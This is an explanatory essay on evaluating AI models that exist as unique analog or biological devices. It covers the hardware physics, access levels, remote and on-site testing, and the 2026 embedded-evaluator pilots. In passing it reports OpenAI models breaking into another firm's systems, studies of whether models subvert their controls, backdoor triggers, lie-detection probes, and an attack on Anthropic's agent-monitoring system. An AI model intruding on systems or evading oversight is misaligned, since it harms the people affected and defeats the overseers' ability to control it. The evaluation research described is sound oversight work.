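# Independent evaluation of AI models that exist as unique physical devices

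## Why some AI models cannot be sent to an evaluator as a file

In an independent evaluation, people outside the organisation that built an AI model measure what it can do, look for the ways it fails, and check whether it behaves as its developer describes. Current methods are designed for digital models, which exist as files and run the same way on any suitable computer. A *device-bound model* is one whose behaviour depends on the particular hardware it runs on, so nobody can fully copy it as a file. A neural network that computes with the electrical properties of one analog chip can be device-bound, as can a culture of living nerve cells. Two devices of the same design may therefore behave differently, and a single device may change over months.

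None of today's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) is device-bound. Engineers' knowledge of device-bound computation comes from small analog chips and simulations of larger ones, so any claim about a large device-bound model is an extrapolation.

### What a weight file gives an evaluator

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs are right. In a digital model each weight is a short string of bits, and the weight file lists all of them. A network with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Anybody who loads that file onto suitable processors, along with a description of how the layers connect, has the same network as the developer. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*,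 Geoffrey Hinton describes this as a trade in which digital machines need high energy and precise fabrication, but people can run exactly the same model on physically different hardware.

When a model is a file, evaluators can start a thousand copies and ask each one different questions, so a test that needs a year of machine time finishes within a working day. After a long conversation, or after extra training meant to bring out hidden abilities, they can reload the file to restore the original model. This also lets them try two versions of a question on a model in the same state. A second laboratory can load the file and check the first laboratory's result. Repeated runs can still differ, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and processors may add numbers in a varying order. But evaluators can keep the random choices the same in each run, and the remaining differences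 are usually small.

Evaluators with *black-box access* see only a model's inputs and outputs, while those with *white-box access* also see its weights and internal activity, and can look for signals that precede a false answer. Black-box testers often never hold the model file, but they still benefit from it because the developer can run as many identical copies as the testing needs. An analog device cannot be copied this way. Its internal activity consists of voltages and currents, so white-box evaluators have to measure it with instruments that have errors of their own.

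### How an analog chip stores a weight

The reason to build a model that cannot be sent as a file is to save energy. An ordinary processor fetches weights from memory each time it uses them. According to *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023), moving data to and from off-chip memory takes nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. Analog in-memory computing avoids moving the weights by doing the arithmetic in the memory that stores them.

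It works through Ohm's law. Each memory cell has a conductance *G*, a measure of how easily current passes through it. Put a voltage *V* across the cell and the current is *I* = *GV*, which is already a multiplication. Engineers arrange the cells in a grid, apply the inputs as voltages along the rows, and let the currents from all cells in a column run together into one wire, where they add up:

*I<sub>j</sub>* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G<sub>ij</sub>V<sub>i</sub>*

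If a column has two cells of 20 and 50 microsiemens, with inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the cells pass 2 and 10 microamperes and the wire carries the sum, 12. A converter at the end of the column turns that current into a digital number. Every column does this at once, so the grid multiplies a matrix of weights by a list of inputs in one step. Weights can be negative but conductances cannot, so designers commonly use two cells for each weight and subtract one conductance from the other. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight as *W* = *s*(*G*<sup>+</sup> − *G*<sup>−</sup>), where *s* is a scale factor for the whole system.

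Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, describe a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that uses this scheme. They bonded a logic chip onto flash memory similar to that in storage drives, and set each memory cell to one of 16 conductance levels instead of storing bits. They wrote an image classifier with 11 million weights into the memory, ran the matrix multiplications on the chip and did the remaining operations in software. On a test with ten categories of image, the chip got 95.96% right, compared with 96.39% for the same network run entirely in software. With a hundred categories, the chip got 76.57% right and the software version 79.8%. The intended weights still exist as a file, but an evaluator who tested only that file would have overestimated the chip's accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points on the first test and about 3 on the second.

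### Where the differences between chips come from

*Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) notes that no two electrical components have identical characteristics. These differences arise in manufacturing, and an analog computation is exposed to them in the cells, the wires (which lose some voltage along their length) and the converters. A digital circuit tolerates such differences because it only has to tell a 0 from a 1. An analog circuit has no such margin, so a cell that conducts 3% too well holds a weight that is 3% too large.

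Writing the weights adds its own error. In phase-change memory, a common type, an electric pulse melts or recrystallises part of a tiny volume of material, and the proportion of glass to crystal sets the conductance. Dupuis and colleagues sent repeated identical pulses to 1,189 phase-change cells and to 1,268 memristors, which are cells whose resistance depends on a conducting filament. Each pulse changed the conductance by a partly random amount that also depended on the cell's existing state. The usual remedy, called *program and verify*, is to send a pulse, read the cell and correct it until the conductance is close enough. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) used this method to write eighteen target values ten times each, accepting anything within 2% of the target, which is good precision for such a memory. With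 that tolerance, writing the same file twice, even to the same chip, gives two slightly different sets of weights.

Some cells fail and stay stuck at one value whatever the engineers write to them. In simulations reported in *NeuroSim V1.5* (2025), stuck cells reduced the accuracy of image classifiers more than drift or ordinary variation between cells did. Stuck cells are in different places on each chip, so, like fabrication and writing errors, they add to *between-device variation*, the differences in behaviour from one unit to another.

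*Within-device variation* is the difference between repeated runs of the same test on one unit. Its main source is read noise. Heat alone makes the current through a cell fluctuate. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) gives the variance of this thermal noise as 4*k<sub>B</sub>TG*Δ*f*, where *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature, *G* the cell's conductance and Δ*f* the bandwidth of the reading, so faster readings are noisier. Slower fluctuations in the material add to this noise. An evaluator who fixes every random choice in the software can therefore still get different answers to the same question.

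*Drift* is gradual change in the stored values. In phase-change memory the glassy part slowly relaxes after writing and its conductance falls, roughly as

*G*(*t*) = *G*(*t*<sub>0</sub>)(*t*/*t*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−ν</sup>

The exponent ν differs between materials and cell designs. Syed and colleagues measured a median of 0.006 in a version of their cell built to suppress drift. By the formula, such a cell loses about 8% of its conductance between one second and twelve days after writing. With an exponent of 0.1, it would lose three-quarters. The exponent also varies from cell to cell and with the level stored, so the weights change relative to one another and a single correction factor cannot repair the whole chip. Ulmann and colleagues note that periodic retraining or recalibration may become necessary, which would change the model again after the evaluator has tested it.

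These errors limit how finely a chip can represent a weight. Syed and colleagues put the effective precision of the best earlier analog memories at 3 to 4 bits, or 8 to 16 distinguishable levels. They got more than 5 bits from a small array of their own cells.

The last source of difference is deliberate, as some devices are designed to keep learning after manufacture. Two such units differ because they have learned from different data, or because random writing steps produced different results from the same data.

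### Hinton's mortal computation

In 2022 Hinton proposed exploiting the quirks of individual chips, which engineers mostly treat as errors to suppress. The final sections of his paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* describe learning on hardware whose connections and responses vary from one unit to the next in ways nobody has measured. The learning procedure adjusts the weights until that particular hardware gives good outputs, so the weights come to depend on its quirks. Hinton wrote that such weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" and that the computation "dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). He named this *mortal computation*. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because the weights are still usable after the machine is gone.

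The one remaining way to pass on an analog computer's knowledge is for a younger computer to learn to mimic its outputs, a process Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. The imitation would be a poor substitute for a copy in safety testing, because its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it, and these are likely to miss rare behaviour, which evaluators care a great deal about.

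Ororbia and Friston widen the term "mortal computation" to cover any system, living or artificial, whose information processing is inseparable from its physical substrate. When the substrate fails, they say, the system's behaviour and "quirks" are among the things lost. Kleiner, whose subject is consciousness, attempts a formal definition based on how digital processors work. Every digital processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of elementary operations such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A program is a sequence and combination of these operations, and any machine that can carry them out can run the program. Kleiner therefore defines a computation as immortal if it can be built from some class of reference computations by sequence and combination, and as mortal otherwise.

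Read literally, this definition is too broad, because any computation could serve as its own reference. Kleiner's discussion adds the missing condition that a whole class of hardware must be able to carry out the reference operations. The definition also leaves open what sort of obstacle mortality is, and Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. On the *epistemic* reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one that no outside programmer knows in full. On the *ontic* reading, it uses properties of the hardware that no ordinary program has. The choice matters less for testing than for a theory of mind, because on either reading an evaluator has no file to test until somebody measures the device well enough to simulate it. On the epistemic reading, though, better measurement could in principle turn a device-bound model back into a file.

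A yes-or-no definition does not fit actual chips well. The IBM and Micron chip runs a network that also exists as software, and performs only slightly worse than the software version. Ulmann and colleagues still use "mortal computation" for analog chips of this type, on the grounds that engineers cannot train a network once and copy its weights from chip to chip without losing accuracy. It is clearer to reserve "mortal computation", Hinton's term, for cases where the learned values work only on the hardware that learned them, and to sort device-bound models by how much of the model a file can still capture.

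### Shared-weight, tuned and individually trained devices

A **shared-weight device** received the same trained weights as others of its design and differs from them only through physical imperfections. For example, the designers of the IBM and Micron chip could write its 11 million weights into a second chip. The file describes what every unit should be, and the evaluator's problem is that the unit being tested differs from that description. Developers can reduce the effect of these differences in advance by *noise-aware training*, which adds simulated hardware errors while the network learns so that it depends less on exact values.

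A **tuned device** starts with shared weights, which are then adjusted to suit its own hardware. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated an efficient way of doing this for language models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and trained a small set of added weights using low-rank adaptation, a standard technique. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix *W*, for example, the technique adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training the added weights adapts the model to the new task and compensates for hardware errors at the same time.

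The errors in that simulation were limited converter precision, noisy inputs and a finite number of conductance levels, which are largely common to all chips of the same design. On a physical chip, the added weights would also compensate for flaws specific to that chip, such as stuck cells and badly written weights. On another chip, they would correct for flaws that chip does not have. An evaluator who received both the shared and the added weights as files would still lack the original chip, which the added weights were fitted to.

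An **individually trained device** learned on its own hardware and has no usable weights to transfer. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, study circuits of this kind, in which every connection is a transistor and the voltage on its gate is the weight. For each example the circuit settles twice. First it receives the inputs and its outputs go where they will. Then it receives the same inputs while the trainer holds the outputs slightly nearer to the right answer. Each transistor changes its gate voltage according to the difference between the two states at its own position:

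d*G<sub>e</sub>*/d*t* = −γ ∂(*P*<sup>C</sup> − *P*<sup>F</sup>)/∂*G<sub>e</sub>*

Here *P* is a physical quantity that the circuit minimises as it settles, C and F mark the held and free states, *G<sub>e</sub>* is the adjustable value of one connection, and γ sets the speed of learning. No central processor computes the updates. A transistor that conducts too well takes part in the learning uncorrected, and its neighbours adjust to it.

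Experimenters have built such nonlinear circuits with at most 32 transistors. The larger ones exist in simulation, where Pandey and colleagues trained a circuit of 1,247 transistors to read handwritten digits and got 353 of 360 test images right. They then trained three more with random mismatch between the transistors and noise in the measurements, and each reached 96.9% accuracy, or eleven errors. This is encouraging for the method, but an evaluator would also need to know whether the three circuits fail on the same eleven images. Someone could save all of a circuit's gate voltages to a file, but those values are right only for the transistors used in training.

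Cultured neurons are the extreme case. Ulmann and colleagues place organoids, small pieces of neural tissue grown in the laboratory, at the far end of their range of biological computers. Organoids compute through electrical activity and the tissue's own rewiring. The review separates systems whose parameters stay fixed during a computation from those whose parameters change with the inputs, the internal state and the outputs. Neural tissue that rewires itself as it works is in the second group. Nobody wrote its weights, and testing it may change it. Starting from identical cells would not help much, because even genetically identical populations respond to the same input in a range of ways. Ulmann and colleagues regard biological computing as a specialised approach for applications in living systems, such as biosensing, not as a rival to general-purpose AI.

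### How far the hardware has come by late 2026

Analog chips hold few parameters by the standards of AI. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest programmable analog arrays at about a million parameters and the largest single chips, which combine many arrays, at fewer than 100 million. Vendors' figures are consistent with this. *M1076 Analog Matrix Processor* (Vision Systems Design, 2022) lists a Mythic chip at up to 80 million weights, and *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem has sent a design for up to 64 million weights to be manufactured.

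| Chip | Memory type | Weights on the chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic M1076 | Flash | up to 80 million | Vision Systems Design |
| TetraMem MLX300 (design complete, October 2026) | Resistive | up to 64 million, 4 bits each | Peddie |
| IBM and Micron prototype (2026) | Flash | about 25 million | Narayanan and colleagues |
| Two phase-change research chips (2023) | Phase-change | about 9 million and 4 million | Narayanan and colleagues |
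| Resistive-memory research chip (2025) | Resistive | about 65,000 | Narayanan and colleagues |

Wright and colleagues estimate that the largest current AI models have around a trillion parameters. One such model would need 12,500 chips with the capacity of the M1076. Mythic (2025) says in a funding announcement that its architecture can serve language models of more than a trillion parameters in data centres, but the announcement does not demonstrate this. Research on language models for analog hardware has used far smaller models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the models in earlier studies had 1 to 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues reached 8 billion, but in simulation.

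Wright and colleagues propose to escape the limit by giving up reprogramming. The weights of what they call a *physical foundation model* would be built into the material at manufacture. In their worked example, light performs the computation as it passes through a block of glass with a fine internal structure, and each parameter takes up roughly one cubic wavelength. A trillion parameters would fit in a rod about a millimetre across and a metre long, and they think 10<sup>18</sup> parameters are possible in principle. They describe the calculations as rough, with some cost estimates probably off by more than a factor of ten, and the devices as purely hypothetical. Such a rod would start as a shared-weight device, since every rod would follow the same plan. Wright and colleagues also suggest that programmable electronics beside the glass could compensate for differences between the finished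 rod and the plan, and a rod corrected this way would be a tuned device.

A model can be permanently wired into a chip without being device-bound. For example, the start-up Taalas has built a chip, the HC1, with the language model Llama 3.1 8B wired into it. The chip is digital, so its weights are exact, and an evaluator can test the same weights on any other digital machine.

### Unit, design and fleet

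When copies of a model differ, evaluators must state whether a test result applies to a unit, a design or a fleet. A *unit* is one physical device, a *design* is the specification it was built to, and a *fleet* is all the devices built to that specification. Evaluators seldom have to specify which they mean for a digital model, because the three are nearly the same, but for a device-bound model a claim about one is separate from claims about the other two.

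A claim about the unit might be that this device gave dangerous instructions in 3 of 10,000 attempts during one week in March. This is the easiest kind of claim to support, but drift and recalibration limit how long the result applies to the device. A claim about the design might be that any device within the specified tolerances stays below some failure rate. Supporting it takes both test results and an argument about what those tolerances allow. A claim about the fleet might be that at least 99% of the 5,000 units sold stay below that rate. It has to cover units with faults that were missed at the factory and units that have changed since leaving it.

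How much a test of one unit shows about others depends on the kind of device. Shared-weight devices are meant to have the same weights, so testing one provides a good deal of evidence about the rest if the physical errors are small and well measured. For results to carry over between tuned devices, the design has to include the tuning procedure, and the procedure has to work on bad chips as well as good ones. The specification of an individually trained device fixes the circuit and the learning rule, but not what each unit will learn. A result from one such device is evidence about the others only to the extent that someone has shown that the same training leads different units to the same behaviour.

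## Where the testing can take place: by remote connection, at the evaluator's laboratory or at the developer's site

If the developer connects a device-bound model to a network, outside evaluators can send it questions and read its answers from anywhere, which is enough for most tests of behaviour. But they have to be near the device to inspect it, to measure its voltages and currents with their own instruments, or to be sure that their questions reach it. For that, they can borrow the device for their own laboratory or visit the developer's site.

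The evidence about these arrangements comes from evaluations of digital models, most of them in 2026. Conclusions about analog or living hardware are inferred from that evidence, and lending a device has no known precedent in AI evaluation.

### Querying the device over a network

Evaluators already do most of their work remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of frontier models have typically tested a version of the model through an API, an interface that lets one computer send requests to another. The model stays on the developer's machines. If an analog device replaced those machines, the evaluator's end of the connection would look the same. Evaluators could still give the model exams in chemistry or programming, try to talk it out of its refusals, compare its answers about different groups of people,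 or give it software tools and observe how it uses them.

The developer could also send some of the model's internal activity over the same connection. In a chip like IBM and Micron's, analog arrays do the matrix multiplications and software does the rest, so the result of each multiplication is converted to a digital number that the developer could forward along with the answer. But in the transistor circuits that Pandey and colleagues study, the whole network settles at once, and measuring the voltages inside it requires attaching an instrument.

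The main drawback is the time testing takes. A developer can run a digital model on thousands of processors, but a single device is limited to its own speed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account of on-site work by a nonprofit evaluator, reports that OpenAI let the investigators put up to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute through one of its models. A device that handles 100 tokens a second would need 46 days to process that many. Running continuously for four weeks, it would handle about 240 million tokens, or 120,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, which is plenty for a question-and-answer test. But AI agents working on long tasks can use millions of tokens in a single run. At two million tokens a run, the device could complete only 120 runs in those four weeks, and nobody else could use it during that time.

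In a remote test, the developer controls everything between the evaluator's computer and the device. It could connect a different device or a digital simulation, and the evaluator would need a way to detect the substitution. It could also read the test questions as they arrive, recalibrate the device shortly before each session, or keep it at a temperature where it makes fewer errors than it would in use. It could even present the model's genuine answer to one question as its answer to another.

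### When more queries can replace deeper access

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured three things, including how easily an auditor can catch that last trick. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how much of the audited model's internals the probe could see, how many queries it got, and how large it was. If two mixtures of these resources give equally good audits, an auditor who is refused one can ask for more of another.

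In Goyal and colleagues' first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. They trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, each with five input features. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to as many as 100 per estimate cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An auditor estimating this gap for a device-bound model would therefore lose almost no accuracy by testing it only over a network.

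The second task was to detect the switched answers. For each substitute, the simulated developer used the most similar input that led to the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped the probes that had this additional access, but there was little gain beyond about 100 per classifier.

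Remote querying, when the evaluator receives only answers, makes one kind of cheating easy and gives the least protection against it. An evaluator at the device can guard against it more simply by entering the question there and reading the result from the hardware, provided none of the developer's software handles either step.

For the third task, lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Given a question and a reply, the probe predicted whether the reply was a lie.

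| What the probe saw | Transcripts used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply, no hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 100 | 0.92 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing layer, except in one of the four models, Mistral. Layers further from the output each added 0.01 or less. This favors remote testing of hybrid chips, where the one useful layer is already in digital form and the developer could send it at little expense.

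These results call for some caution. With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but 0.67 on new types, and extra data often lowered the second figure. The probes in the first two tasks were trained on more than a thousand other classifiers, and doing the same for individually trained devices would require as many devices or simulations. The study also used exact activations, and nobody has repeated it with the noisy readings that an analog device would give.

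### What the proposed access and assurance levels would mean for a device

Developers and evaluators have lacked a common way to describe access. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't spell out what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model, information about it (such as its training data and the developer's own test results) and time. Its grey-box category, between black-box and white-box access, gives evaluators some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

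| Level | What evaluators receive | What a device-bound model would allow |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Answers and written reasoning; versions from earlier in training; a version without safety training; filters they can switch off; basic information; at least 20 working days | Answers, reasoning and filters. Other versions only if the developer can load them onto a device or has kept separate devices |
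| AL2 | Also word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and further training on the evaluator's data | Probabilities and word choice on most hybrid designs. Further training changes the device, unless the changes sit in removable digital weights |
| AL3 | Also full internal activity, gradients (how the output would respond to a small change in each weight), detailed training data and more than 20 working days | All the documents. Internal activity only as instruments or converters report it, and gradients only as estimates |

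Even the lowest access level, AL1, can be hard to provide for a device-bound model, because it includes access to other versions of the model. For a digital model, these are additional files. The developer of a shared-weight device can write an earlier set of weights onto a spare chip, with the usual small errors. An individually trained device overwrites its earlier state as it learns. Even if its developer saved the earlier values, they work only in the same circuit, so the current model is unavailable while the old one is running. Living tissue has no saved state to restore.

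The loss at AL3 is smaller than it looks when compared with actual practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week instead of 20 working days. They add that developers can provide white-box tools through an API or on site without handing over the weights.

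The paper says that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. Its example is backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A backdoor affects perhaps one input in billions, so testers who can only ask questions will probably never find the trigger, however many documents they have read. Goyal and colleagues did not test for backdoors. Their fairness result concerns an average, which more queries always estimate more precisely. More queries to a remote device can therefore replace deeper access when the evaluator wants to know how the model usually behaves, but they are a poor replacement in the search for rare, deliberately hidden behaviour.

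Access levels describe what evaluators receive, whereas the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define in *Frontier AI Auditing* describe how much confidence the conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, and at the fourth they can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the first level the best of current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and think the top two are not yet feasible.

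Remote querying of a device could support the first level. The second level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. For a device, this would mean calibration logs, repair histories and interviews with the engineers who tune it, all of which a developer of analog hardware could provide. Ruling out deception would be harder, because an evaluator who has never been near the device has only the developer's word that it exists. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to include their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Recalibrating or repairing a device would be an obvious reason for a finding to lapse.

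### Borrowing the device

Evaluators can run the widest range of tests when they borrow the device. They can do everything they could do remotely, but without the developer seeing the questions. They can also open the case, vary the temperature and supply voltage, measure power use, and attach their own instruments. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with consumer product testing laboratories under controlled terms, so this arrangement has precedent outside AI.

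Whether it is practical to send the device to the evaluator's laboratory depends on its size. An accelerator card with a few analog chips fits in a parcel, but the 12,500 Mythic chips needed for a trillion-parameter model, with their power supply, cooling and coordinating digital system, would not. Neural tissue would have to travel with whatever keeps it alive. Even a small device may need recalibration when it arrives, which would make it a slightly different model from the one the developer sent. Damage in transit could also change the model. The developer also goes without the device for at least the 20 working days of AL1 plus the journeys, which matters a great deal if it is the only one but little if there are 5,000 similar units.

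A device's owner can at least tell whether it has come back, whereas someone can steal a perfect copy of a weight file without the owner ever noticing. But a dishonest borrower with enough time could measure the conductances of a shared-weight device and recover a fair approximation of the weights, or train another model to imitate its answers. A developer would also want to know a lot about the laboratory's security before lending its only trained device, because evaluators are targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. It believes that they reached no sensitive information.

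When testing takes place at the evaluator's laboratory, the developer's main influence comes before shipping, because it chooses which unit to send and can pick the best one, freshly calibrated. The evaluator could remove that choice by buying a unit on the open market, but not if the device is still in development or used only by the developer.

### Visiting the device

Testing at the developer's site makes sense when the hardware is too large, delicate or valuable to move. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that on-site examination is normal in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. In AI, according to the paper, it would let evaluators work with sensitive systems under physical security, follow up surprises, and ask the staff to explain what the evaluators are seeing. The paper also lists drawbacks, which are that visitors may see secrets unrelated to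 their task and that hosting them takes up staff time. Developers can respond by supervising the visitors, limiting what they take away, and requiring a cooling-off period in their contracts.

Evaluators also have a reason to be on site early, while an individually trained device is still learning. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. The developer of a digital model can save versions during training for evaluators to study later, but if a device has overwritten its earlier states, evaluators who did not watch it learn have to rely on the developer's records.

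Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's premises and systems, began examining frontier AI companies in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

For METR's next visit, two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, after the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or query the model mainly involved, which OpenAI had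 deactivated and encrypted.

The visit was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice because the first sets of data were incomplete, and the number of agent transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. METR could not repeat some of its earlier experiments on the full data. Evaluators who visit a device should also expect to return, with the added difficulty that the device may have drifted between visits.

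METR could publicly describe the general scope and terms of its work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public report, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

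Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since publicly committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models has prompted concern in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Yet the public version of the report leaves out most of the key evidence. Reports on an analog device would be especially prone to such omissions, because the measurements supporting them (conductances, error rates, the layout of the arrays) are also the design secrets a developer would most want to remove.

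OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The company Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of the models' neural networks, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests.

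OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, supplies the computers they use on site, and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will test at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but may not publish results about it.

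Two of these rules, on equipment and on repairs, would matter more for a physical device. If the developer supplies the equipment, the evaluator's readings are only as trustworthy as the developer's calibration of it, so evaluators would want to bring their own meters or at least a reference component of known value. On repairs, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The developer of a digital model can fix a fault and keep the faulty version for anyone who wants to check the finding, but adjusting a physical device may destroy the only example of the fault. The evaluator would therefore need to finish measuring before the engineers start.

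### The dispute over the evaluators' independence

Critics say the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Von Arx worries about such limits because evaluators find their blind spots by talking to staff. The same concern would apply to analog hardware, where the technician who recalibrates a device every week probably knows things about it that nobody has written down.

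OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and calls the pilot a first step towards a broader assessment planned for early 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose four credible partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He adds that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

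Money is the more familiar threat to independence, and the evaluators have partly dealt with it. METR and Transluce took no payment from OpenAI for their work, though OpenAI covered the computing, including roughly $400,000 in credits for METR's six days. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It has also criticised Anthropic, which gives it access; METR (2026) said in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

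The harder problem is that the developer can stop inviting outside evaluators. METR writes that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. This admission seems more worrying than any single redaction, because readers can see where text was redacted but not where the writers softened a sentence. A device-bound model would increase the pressure to soften reports. If a digital model is already on public sale, an evaluator who loses privileged access can still test the version customers use. If the only device is in the developer's building, an evaluator who is no longer invited can't test the model at all.

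Staffing is a weakness even when the evaluator and developer have a good relationship. METR's three-person team had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much to read, so the team left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Measuring analog hardware would also require electrical engineers, and a developer that has to approve each visitor could unintentionally exclude the one person who knows how the memory cells behave.

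Evaluators mainly respond to these problems by disclosing the conditions they worked under. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest to something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can use this information to judge how much to trust a conclusion, but it does not replace the missing evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further, calling for continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, terms agreed in advance, and a reason from the developer each time it refuses a request.

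### Limits that come from physics and limits that come from contracts

Most of the restrictions on the 2026 visits, including the seven questions, the approved employees and the ban on publishing results about internal models, came from agreements that the parties could change. Even the model that METR could not query still existed as an encrypted file. If it had been a device that kept learning after the incident, no agreement could have restored the version that misbehaved.

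Some limits on testing are physical. A device can do only so many calculations a second, it can be in only one place, and instruments measure its internal state with some error. Visiting the developer's site can reduce that error only if the evaluators may attach instruments. Evaluators who only type questions into a terminal there learn little more about the hardware than they would by remote connection.

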